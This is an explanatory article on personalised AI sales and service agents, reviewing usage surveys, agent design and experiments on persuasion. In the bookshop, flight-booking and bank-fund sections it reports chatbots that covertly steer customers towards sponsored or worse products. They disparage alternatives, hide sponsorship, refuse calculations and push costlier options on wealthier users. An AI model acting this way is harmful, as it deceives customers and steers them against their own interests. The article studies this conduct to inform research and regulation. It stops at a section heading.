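# Personalised AI Agents in Sales and Customer Service: Effects on Trust, Choice and Autonomy

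## What personalised customer agents are and how their effects are measured

A customer agent is an AI system that talks with customers on a company's behalf to sell, advise or give support. Newer agents run on a large language model, a type of program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes each reply afresh instead of picking it from a script. An agent is personalised when what it says or offers depends on information about the individual customer, such as past purchases, monthly use, an old complaint or a job the customer mentioned in passing.

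The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, reports in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that companies use AI agents to handle service requests, process refunds and help with shopping, mostly within narrow limits and often with a human ready to take over. These agents belong to the seller, whereas a personal agent would deal with sellers on the consumer's behalf. *Are Service Providers Ready for a Future with Personal AI-Agents?* (Cambridge Service Alliance, 2026) classifies personal agents by how far the consumer and provider share goals and by which of them has control.

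Debates about customer agents often conflate three questions: how persuasive a chatbot is, how much more persuasive it becomes when it tailors its words to one person, and whose interests it serves. Answering one does not answer the others, and most of the confusion arises because people cite experiments on one question as evidence about another.

### How many people use them

Surveys measure the use of general AI tools such as ChatGPT much better than the use of companies' own agents. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% of adults use chatbots daily and 51% don't use them. In the EU, around 40% of people use generative AI at least weekly,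 according to the European Commission survey covered in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* shows that in 2025 private use was more common there than use for work or study.

The most careful figure on the use of AI in shopping concerns financial products. The pollster Yonder surveyed 5,026 British adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 67% used AI for some purpose. Of those who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI to help. For ordinary goods, there are polls of what shoppers intend to do. *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) reports a YouGov finding that 34% of holiday shoppers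 planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a fairly similar result from a Bank of America survey, in which 72% of Americans had no plan to use AI for holiday shopping.

There is less data on customer service. Gartner (2026), which sells advice to companies, surveyed 3,566 individual and business customers. It found that customers with a service problem were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Self-reports like these probably undercount contact with companies' AI agents, because customers who mistook an agent for a person would not report it.

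### One message, from question to reply

Suppose Ruth's phone contract ends next month, and she asks about her options in the company's chat window. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent in live use in enough detail to trace how it would process a question like hers.

The software first loads the saved conversation history and cuts it to a fixed length. A language model reads the new message, sorts it into one of seven kinds of request and rewrites it as a search query. Two searches then run at the same time. One searches the company's answers to frequently asked questions by both wording and meaning and ranks the results. The other fetches the fields of the customer's record that the agent has permission to read and checks them against the company's rules. For Ruth, the second search might return the end date of her contract and a rule that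 lets customers in their last month switch without a fee. A language model receives both sets of results and either answers, asks the customer a question or hands over to a human. Ordinary code outside the model limits how many times it may ask and controls when a human takes over.

Ruth sees a reply in plain prose and a few related questions, but not the rules that matched or the scores behind the ranking. In a review after launch, Wu and colleagues report 89.52% accuracy for this design, compared with 79.00% for the company's older system, which only searched documents. These figures measure whether answers are correct, but an agent can describe every plan correctly and still mention the wrong plans.

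Other designs similarly keep the customer's data separate from the company's documents. Each customer-service dialogue in *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) comes with a list of products, a list of common questions and a user record unique to that dialogue, and only the user record is about the customer.

The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, governs the whole process, and the customer normally cannot see it. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for conversational agents, includes such instructions for a fictional phone company. The agent may help with technical faults, overdue bills, suspended lines and plan options. It must refuse requests that break the policy, must not give subjective recommendations, and may transfer the customer to a human only when the request is beyond what it can do. Under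 these instructions, Ruth would get a list of plans but no advice. If the operator added one line, such as an order to present the unlimited plan first and dwell on its benefits, the same agent would be selling to her.

Wu and colleagues replay logged conversations to find out whether a bad answer came from the search, the ranking or the final choice, and then correct the documents, the rules or the model. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system that shows human support staff two draft replies while they serve a customer. The staff record which reply they prefer, whether they used it and what it lacked, and this feedback becomes training data for the model.

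Personal data enters this chain through the customer record, stored memories and the conversation itself. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny observes that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal information useful for targeting. A person's clicks or values give a seller more precise information than age or sex, which may be too broad to help much.

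The company's interests influence the agent chiefly through the system prompt. They can also influence it through the catalogue, if the search puts the most profitable plans at the top, and through the logs, if the company counts a chat as a success when it ends in a sale rather than when the customer's problem is solved. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* warned that finer and more lasting personalisation could make it harder to see steering, which means moving a customer towards an option that someone else wants them to choose.

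How much data an agent uses and whom it serves are separate choices. A phone company can give the agent a customer's full record and tell it to find the cheapest plan that covers her needs, or withhold the record and tell it to push the most expensive plan on everyone. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an online bookshop with a chat agent. They gave two versions of the chat the same interface but told the model in only one of them to steer readers towards sponsored books, which they had picked at random. The two choices can still affect each other, since models told to persuade tailored their pitch to the reader more often for sponsored books than for the rest.

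### Three uses of one customer record

Suppose Ruth's record shows that she has been a customer for six years, uses about 12 gigabytes of data a month and bought a handset last spring. In an earlier chat, she also mentioned that she is a nurse on night shifts. The agent can use this information in quite different ways.

The agent can choose which offer to show. Ruth uses 12 gigabytes, so it shows her a 15-gigabyte plan and leaves out the unlimited one. Researchers who study tailored messages use a related term, content matching. Choosing the offer changes what Ruth can buy, or at least what she knows she can buy. This use of personalisation can do her the most good, but also the most harm, since the company might be able to work out from the same record how high a price she would accept before leaving.

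It can keep the plan and price the same but frame the argument for her, explaining that 15 gigabytes is enough for the quiet hours of a night shift. This is called contextualisation, which means putting the same case in terms of a person's work, studies or interests. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this on its own in an experiment with 407 people. Their assistant used the same pre-written arguments for everyone, but for about half of the participants it explained them with analogies from the participant's own job, field of study or hobbies.

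An agent can also signal familiarity, for example by greeting Ruth by name and asking about the phone she bought in the spring. This greeting has no bearing on which plan suits her. Researchers in this field call addressing someone by name "identification", and mentioning past purchases works in a similar way.

A commercial agent may well do all of this in a single reply, which makes a sale hard to explain. Ruth may have signed because the plan fits, which is good service, or because the night-shift argument or the greeting persuaded her. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such framing adds persuasive power, and only designs that vary one use while holding the others fixed can help settle the question.

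### What researchers measure

Satisfaction is how good the customer found the exchange, usually measured with a rating scale at the end. Trust is the customer's belief that the agent is competent and well-meaning. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale, and scored trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust. A single trust score can miss important differences, because people trust AI tools more for some things than others. In the FCA survey, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information.

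Persuasion is a change of attitude caused by a message. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants read an expert panel's advice on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. They rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the drop measured persuasion. Salvi and colleagues use the word for the share of customers who pick a sponsored product. In their study, one book in five was sponsored, so about 20% of customers would pick one by chance, and only the excess over that counts as influence.

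Reliance means acting on the agent's advice, so it can be measured through people's decisions. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to approve or reject the experts' budget, then to decide again after the chat. They counted a switch from approval to rejection as reliance on the assistant. The decision had no consequences for participants.

Choices with real stakes are more informative. Salvi and colleagues let participants either keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. They offered one dollar because in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash at two dollars, whereas at one dollar about 35% kept the book, which left room for the share to rise or fall. The choice between book and cash measures how much people valued the book they ended up with, but not why they had picked it.

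Autonomy, the ability to choose for reasons one understands and would endorse, is the hardest to measure, and researchers approach it indirectly. One method is a detection question. Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score was the proportion of those books that were truly sponsored, and a reader who had noticed nothing scored zero. (Whether steering that nobody notices is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.)

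The other method is to reveal the truth and let people choose again. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, participants chose between the book and a dollar a second time. Keeping the book is fairly weak evidence that a reader endorses her choice, because the alternative was a dollar, not the book she would have found in a neutral shop. Giving it up is also ambiguous, because annoyance at the trick might lead her to give up a book she would have enjoyed.

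Random assignment means that chance decides which version of the agent each person meets, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, an increase of 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For example, 22.4% of the readers who used an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book, with an interval from 18.3% to 26.5%, so luck alone could explain that result.

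### Why the scores come apart

In the bookshop experiment, readers who chatted with an agent were more satisfied than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within the month. People rate a chat on what they can see at the time, such as speed and tone, but the quality of a purchase often shows only later. If Ruth gives five stars to a quick, friendly conversation, the company's records will still show a satisfied customer when she notices in the third month that she is paying for data she never uses.

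Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In the flood-budget experiment, people who reported knowing more about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but followed it more. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these participants may have overrated their own ability to judge the advice, or may have followed it for strategic reasons without thinking highly of it. In the FCA survey of British consumers, 57% of those who had used AI for their finances called it a reliable source. But when people used it to shop for a particular product, between 14% and 25% reported following its suggestion, depending on the product, and 62% to 80% reported comparing its advice with other sources. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check.

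The results for persuasion and reliance also differed in the flood-budget experiment. The assistant's warmth and its references to a participant's background changed how far confidence in the experts moved, but had no detectable effect on decisions. This may be partly because a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale will seldom turn a yes into a no.

Satisfaction is an especially poor guide to autonomy, because customers who do not notice that an agent is steering them have no reason to rate it lower. A company that tracks only ratings could steer its customers for years without seeing the effect in its scores. In the FCA survey, 63% of respondents were highly concerned that AI in financial services would recommend what benefits companies rather than themselves.

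## A bookshop chatbot told to promote sponsored titles

Researchers had tested chatbots as sellers before 2026. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied personalised ads placed in a chatbot's answers and found that serving them lowered the model's scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. In the same year, Tobias Werner and colleagues published *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. According to Salvi and colleagues, the early experiments relied on choices between two options or on constrained laboratory tasks. Their bookshop offered a large catalogue and let people choose a book they expected to receive.

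The 2,012 participants lived in the US and read e-books at least one day a week. They browsed 5,495 Kindle titles from two lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. The average price was $7.40, though participants paid nothing. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average those books were no better than the others and no closer to a reader's taste.

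### Five versions of the shop

In the search version, readers typed a query and got pages of ten results, with two sponsored books at the top of each page. In the other four versions, readers told a chat agent what they wanted, and it showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored, in a row of cards. For each of these readers, the agent ran on one of five leading models of the time, also chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

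The placement chat put the sponsored book first and showed every book with its ordinary catalogue description. In the persuading chat, the model wrote the descriptions itself, and its system prompt instructed it to nudge readers strongly towards the sponsored book and never reveal this. The labelled chat had the same instruction to persuade, but the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label next to those books. In the covert chat, the system prompt instructed the model to persuade without raising suspicion and to describe all five books at similar length.

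The table gives the main results. Detection accuracy is the average score on the question about which books the system had favoured.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Change in that share once readers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Placement chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
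| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The placement chat's share was 4.4 points higher than the search page's, which could be due to chance. Instructing the model to persuade added another 34.4 points. The persuading model also wrote its own descriptions, while the placement chat used the catalogue's. But the sponsored book was chosen at random, so livelier descriptions of all five books would not have favoured it, and the effect must come from treating the books unequally.

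Salvi and colleagues report no significant differences between the five models, but this is limited evidence that the models had similar effects, since only about 80 readers used each one in each version. In the persuading chat, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. These groups are too small to determine whether a gap like that is real after correcting for the number of comparisons.

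Detection accuracy was low mostly because many readers never became suspicious. Only 22.3% of readers in the persuading chat reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those readers named were sponsored. So people could usually spot the steering if they looked for it. On the search page, about one reader in eight reported bias, and those who did were little better than guessing at identifying the sponsored books.

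### How the models steered

The system prompt told the models to persuade but did not specify how. Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics the models might use, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less attractive. They then had three language models check every book description for each tactic, and counted a tactic only if all three found it. The results closely matched the researchers' own coding of 75 descriptions.

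If a reader asks for a novel about the Second World War, the chatbot might give the sponsored novel a glowing paragraph that links it to a book she said she loved. It might give one rival a flat line about its setting and warn that another has a slow plot. In the persuading chat, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in the rest, and links to the reader's stated tastes were 65 points more common. The models more often added caveats to unsponsored books (by 55 points) and more often described them flatly (by 42 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

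Outright false praise was rare, and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. A shop could therefore forbid its agent to make false statements and lose very little of this influence.

Salvi and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with sponsored choices. They estimate that a conversation in which the model adds caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one is 20.9 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one in which it treats all the books alike. The figure is 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and 11.8 points for personalisation, which here means tying a book to what the reader had said in the chat. Personalisation was the only promotional tactic significantly associated with sponsored choices.

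Salvi and colleagues lean towards the view that running down the alternatives works better than praise, but their data can't settle the question. The models praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, leaving too few conversations without praise to measure its effect. The ranking of the other tactics is also uncertain, since the 95% intervals for caveats (10.9 to 31.0 points) and personalisation (3.8 to 19.8 points) overlap a good deal. When the researchers added measures of style, such as length and confidence of tone, to the same analysis, none of the tactics was quite significant any more.

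A deeper problem is that the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, instead of having them assigned. Someone who chats freely about favourite authors gives the model more to personalise with, and may also be more inclined to take recommendations. The 11.8-point figure could therefore reflect either the tailoring or the reader, and only experiments that switch tailoring on and off can separate the two.

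The covert chat gives somewhat better evidence about method, because there the researchers did change the instructions. The model had to write descriptions of similar length, which made it much harder to dismiss the alternatives in a line. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8 and the gap in personalisation from 65 to 33. The share of readers choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points, and differences in tactics account statistically for 11.8 of those. (With style added, they account for nearly all of it.)

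Concealment reduced the imaginary sponsor's sales by about a third and the share of readers who noticed bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. A seller whose customers seldom notice bias might not think this worthwhile, but one that feared exposure by a journalist or a regulator might well. The covert chat still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

### Whether readers meant it

A reader may pick a sponsored book because she now wants it or because she is giving in to a pushy assistant. To tell these apart, Salvi and colleagues offered people a choice between the book and a dollar, reasoning that those who had merely given in would take the money. They found no significant difference between the versions in the share who kept the book, and they infer that the models produced "genuine conviction".

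That inference seems too strong. The result is evidence against the idea that readers felt pushed and resented it, but it is much weaker evidence that they had come to value the book. In every version, more than 60% of readers preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most had little attachment to the book they picked. The shares who kept their book also cover everyone in a version, including the four in ten users of the persuading chat who had picked an unsponsored book. And the estimates are imprecise. Compared with the search page, the persuading chat could have had any effect from lowering the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points to raising it by about 14.

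Every title in the catalogue came from a list of favourites, so a reader steered from one well-liked novel to another may have lost almost nothing. People would keep books they liked about equally at similar rates, whether or not they had been steered to them. Similar rates would mean much more if the promoted product were clearly worse, as it was in experiments with a bank's chatbot.

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the debriefing, which revealed the sponsored books, would not change this choice, but the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three chats that persuaded. The drop was limited because most readers had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people in the persuading chat who had kept theirs, 26 (about one in six) gave it up, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. On the search page, learning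 that the shop had moved sponsored books to the top made no significant difference.

None of this showed in the ratings. Readers scored their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 in both the placement chat and the persuading chat, compared with 3.85 for the search page. Chatting did not make them any surer that the book suited them.

### What the label did

Interest disclosure means telling customers that the operator gains from certain choices, usually with a "Sponsored" label. Sponsored titles made up 55.5% of choices in the labelled chat and 61.2% in the persuading chat, but the difference was not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels and warnings are probably not enough to protect shoppers.

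The label may have had an effect even though the difference was not significant. The 95% interval for the difference, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of 5 or 6 points.

The two groups also came from different studies. The researchers ran the persuading chat from January 19 to 26, 2026, and the labelled chat from February 9 to 11, with new participants. Because they did not randomly assign people to the two studies, a difference between the groups could have made the label's effect look smaller or larger than it was. A large difference between the groups is unlikely, since both studies used the same platform and screening and ran a few weeks apart.

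Even if the label helped, it did not come close to cancelling the effect of the persuasion. The labelled chat's share was still 28.6 percentage points above the placement chat's, with an interval from 19.5 to 37.8.

One reason the label had so little effect is that the model used almost the same tactics with or without it, though it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the way the chatbot was arguing. The drop after the debriefing fits this explanation, since readers who had seen labels throughout reacted as strongly as those who had seen none.

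Only 39.9% of readers in the labelled chat reported bias, which is harder to interpret. The survey asked whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Some may have answered no because they missed the labels, and others because they considered openly paid promotion ordinary advertising rather than bias.

The experiment has other limits, and persuasion in real shops could be weaker or stronger than it found. It covered a single visit to a shop for one cheap product, and readers had none of their own money at stake. People may resist more when they are buying a laptop or a pension, and over many visits they could grow either more trusting or more wary. A real advertiser would also aim its books at readers likely to enjoy them, which could make persuasion stronger than it was with random sponsorship.

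### How readily models side with a sponsor

The bookshop's system prompts left the models little room to refuse. In the persuading and covert chats, they even included an assurance that participants had agreed to be deceived. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when the operator only makes a suggestion. (This is a different team from the one behind the customer-service agent *Evidence-in-the-Loop*.)

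The researchers set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the assistant to favour certain airlines whose tickets earned the company a commission. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. No real customers took part, so the results measure how readily the models promoted sponsored flights, not how effectively they influenced customers.

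Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to favour a sponsor when the prompt only suggested it, but when the bookshop chatbot was directly ordered to promote sponsored books, readers using Claude Opus 4.5 chose them at least as often as readers using any other model. A model's default behaviour gives customers some protection from a vague system prompt, but perhaps very little from a firm one.

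The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off. They recommended it to 64.1% of customers whose requests suggested a privileged background and to 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. The system prompt did not call for this. The models inferred a customer's status from details such as occupation and adjusted their advice. A rich customer has no more reason than a poor one to pay double for an equivalent flight, even if the high fare hurts them less.

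Recommending the wrong flight is only one way to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived seven conflicts between sponsors' and customers' interests from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs. When a customer asked to buy from a particular airline, GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative in about 90% of cases. Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in about a quarter of cases. Models rarely lied about facts, as with the bookshop chatbot. But GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%, so a model that seldom favours sponsors may still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does. GPT-5.1 also recommended a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, in 71% of cases.

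Customers may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and found a similar central estimate. It then tested four short messages that a customer could add to a request. The best of them cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. Asking for a table can be enough, as the title suggests, presumably because a table puts the two prices side by side. The system prompt contained only a mild suggestion, though, and a firm order might override the customer's request. The defence also depends on the customer thinking to ask, and in the bookshop fewer than one in four readers given the persuading chat noticed that anything was wrong.

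### Advertising in real assistants

In 2024, advertising in chat was still marginal. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) reported that in October Google had announced ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft already had search ads in its assistant, Copilot, and was planning a feature that would draw on the whole conversation instead of the latest message. OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT.

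OpenAI changed its mind and began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 for logged-in US adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). More expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI reported that by August 31 ads were running in more than 40 countries and bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October, it put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

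OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Each ad is labelled and appears separately from the reply. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the software that selects ads runs separately from the software that writes replies. The ad software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to read the chat and nominate candidates. The promised separation is therefore one-way, since the conversation still influences which ads appear.

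In the US test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. At the end of August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads came from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI says that its use of information beyond the current conversation varies with the user's country and settings. Users can switch off personalisation and delete their ad data.

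Advertisers do not see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. However, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes links with data companies that help advertisers send OpenAI records of what people did after seeing an ad, such as buying something. OpenAI also offers "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means lists of people the advertiser already knows.

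OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18 or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Deciding what counts as a sensitive topic takes some judgement. WeightWatchers is among the advertisers whose results have been made public, and a question about losing weight before a wedding could count as health or as shopping.

The bookshop's figure of 61.2% does not apply to ads like these. A labelled card below an independent answer is closest to the placement chat, where sponsored books did only slightly better than chance, though that chat had no labels. Salvi and colleagues also did not test an ad picked to suit the conversation. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures.

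A newer ad format is much closer to the persuading chat. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which lets a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Martechvibe's *OpenAI Partners with Smartly to Bring Conversational Ads to ChatGPT* describes a similar plan for ads that respond to the user. The promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT itself, but it isn't clear that it also covers what a business's agent argues after the user clicks.

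The labelled chat is the best available guide to such agents, though an imperfect one. Its readers knew that the chatbot would promote some books, but it still looked like a general adviser for the whole shop, whereas someone who clicks on an airline's ad presumably expects to hear the airline's case. But the conversation takes place inside an app that the same person may use for impartial advice, and some of their trust in the app could carry over, though no experiment described here measures how much.

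Other companies mix advice and advertising in different ways. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and ads on its apps, so a chat can inform an ad that appears elsewhere. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, recommends products from Amazon's own shop. Wu, Liu and colleagues group assistants like Rufus with chatbots that carry ads, because both have to balance the customer's interests against the company's profit. Rufus is the closest match to the bookshop chatbot in structure, but that does not mean Amazon gives it instructions like the ones Salvi and colleagues wrote.

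Some AI firms are dropping or avoiding ads. *The Era of Ad-Supported AI* (2026) reported in February that the search company Perplexity was phasing out its ads over concerns about users' trust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was deliberately avoiding consumer advertising as of May, according to Aesop Academy (2026). This policy protects people who use Claude directly, but it does not stop another company from building a shopping agent on the same model, as the researchers did with Claude Opus 4.5.

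Banning ads altogether would have a downside. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising. Ads make the service worse for users but also pay for some of its quality, so when a regulator caps them, the platform redesigns its plans and may spend less on the cheap ones. In the model, a moderate cap can still leave users of some cheaper plans better off, because the reduction in ads outweighs the loss of quality. US lawmakers have so far concentrated on children. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

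## A bank chatbot told to promote the worse fund

The bookshop experiment measured how far a chatbot could steer readers, but not how much the steering harmed them, because nobody can prove that one well-liked novel is a worse choice than another. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering people a choice between two investment funds. For each investor, one fund was a dominated option, meaning it paid out less than the other whatever the market did, so the researchers could count mistakes without knowing people's tastes or appetite for risk.

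Human sellers also promote worse products. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research in which insurance agents on commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than another available option. Bank chatbots can reach many customers. Bank of America reports that its assistant, Erica, served nearly 50 million users between 2018 and August 2025, although Erica picks from prepared responses and does not run on a large language model.

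### Why one fund is always better

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. She first decided how much of the 100 to put into an index fund, which follows a whole market instead of picking shares. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. She made this decision once for all six periods. In each period, the market had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

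Only then did she see the exact fees of the two funds, which followed the same fictitious index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3% at the end. If an investor pays in x units each period, her payout is

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth.

Market growth is the same for both funds, so it can't change which one is ahead. The table shows what is left of each payment after both fees, before any growth.

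| Paid in each period | Left with fund A | Left with fund B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 |

The flat fee matters most for small investments and the percentage fee for large ones. The funds are equally good when 0.91(x − 2) = 0.97(x − 6), which gives x = 4 ÷ 0.06, or about 66.7. Investors could only choose whole numbers, so A was better for anyone who invested 66 or less and B for anyone who invested 67 or more.

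The sums at stake were tiny. At average market growth, an investor who paid in 100 units each period and picked the worse fund lost about 22 units, worth less than 6 pence. People might check the fees more carefully before investing a pension, although the same small percentage fees would also compound over decades.

### What the advice did

Three hundred investors chose a fund without any advice. Another 600 could consult a neutrally presented "AI advisor", 600 a chatbot presented as their bank's, and 600 a lay adviser who was another participant in the study. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and were given the amount the investor was paying in and both funds' charges. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better for each of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it answered correctly 99% of the time.

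In the experiment, a random draw decided which fund the chatbot would promote. Its system prompt instructed it to steer undecided investors subtly towards that fund and never to deviate from it or mention the commitment. The prompt supplied no arguments, but it limited answers to three short sentences, barred calculations unless the investor explicitly asked for a simple one, and instructed the chatbot to refuse requests to work out every possible payout.

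The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund the draw had assigned to them. In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned the same bonus, but took no part in the conversation.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
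| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, so more than a third made a mistake. The neutral chatbot cut the share of mistakes to about 13% when it promoted the better fund and raised it to about 66% when it promoted the worse one. Both versions used the same model with the same knowledge, and their instructions differed only in which fund they named. The same ability makes an agent good at explaining fees to confused customers and at misleading them, so a bank could use one system for either purpose.

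Comparisons between rows are a little less reliable than those within a row, because the researchers ran the groups on different days and the participants differed somewhat. For example, 37% of the investors without advice came from Europe, compared with 54% of those with a lay adviser. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. This problem mostly doesn't affect the last column, because within each group the researchers randomly assigned which fund the adviser promoted.

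### Who was right without help

Without advice, investors who paid in 67 units or more, and for whom B was therefore better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time. Those who paid in less chose correctly only 28.1% of the time, far below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of investors choosing it rose to 74.4% with the neutral version and 85.6% with the bank's among those who paid in less, the group with the most to gain. Investors who paid in more had the most to lose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half of them still chose the better one (48.4% with the neutral version and 47.9% with the bank's), compared with 70.5% of those whose lay adviser promoted the worse fund.

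In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Greubel describes biased advice as a danger even to people who would otherwise have made excellent decisions. Greubel and colleagues also question in the paper whether financial literacy is enough to protect investors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because many of the investors who chose correctly may have done so by luck. The shares above imply that roughly four in five investors without advice picked fund B, whether or not it suited them. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may just look for the lowest management fee (the experiment's name for the percentage charge). This rule leads anyone who invests a lot to the right fund.

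There are also some signs that investors understood their choice. People who paid in more scored higher on financial literacy, and investors chose better when the gap between the funds was wider. But the experiment doesn't show which investors had compared the fees properly and which had followed a rule of thumb. It does show that a chatbot can talk people out of a correct choice, though this is less worrying if they didn't know why the choice was correct.

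### Telling investors about the bank's interest

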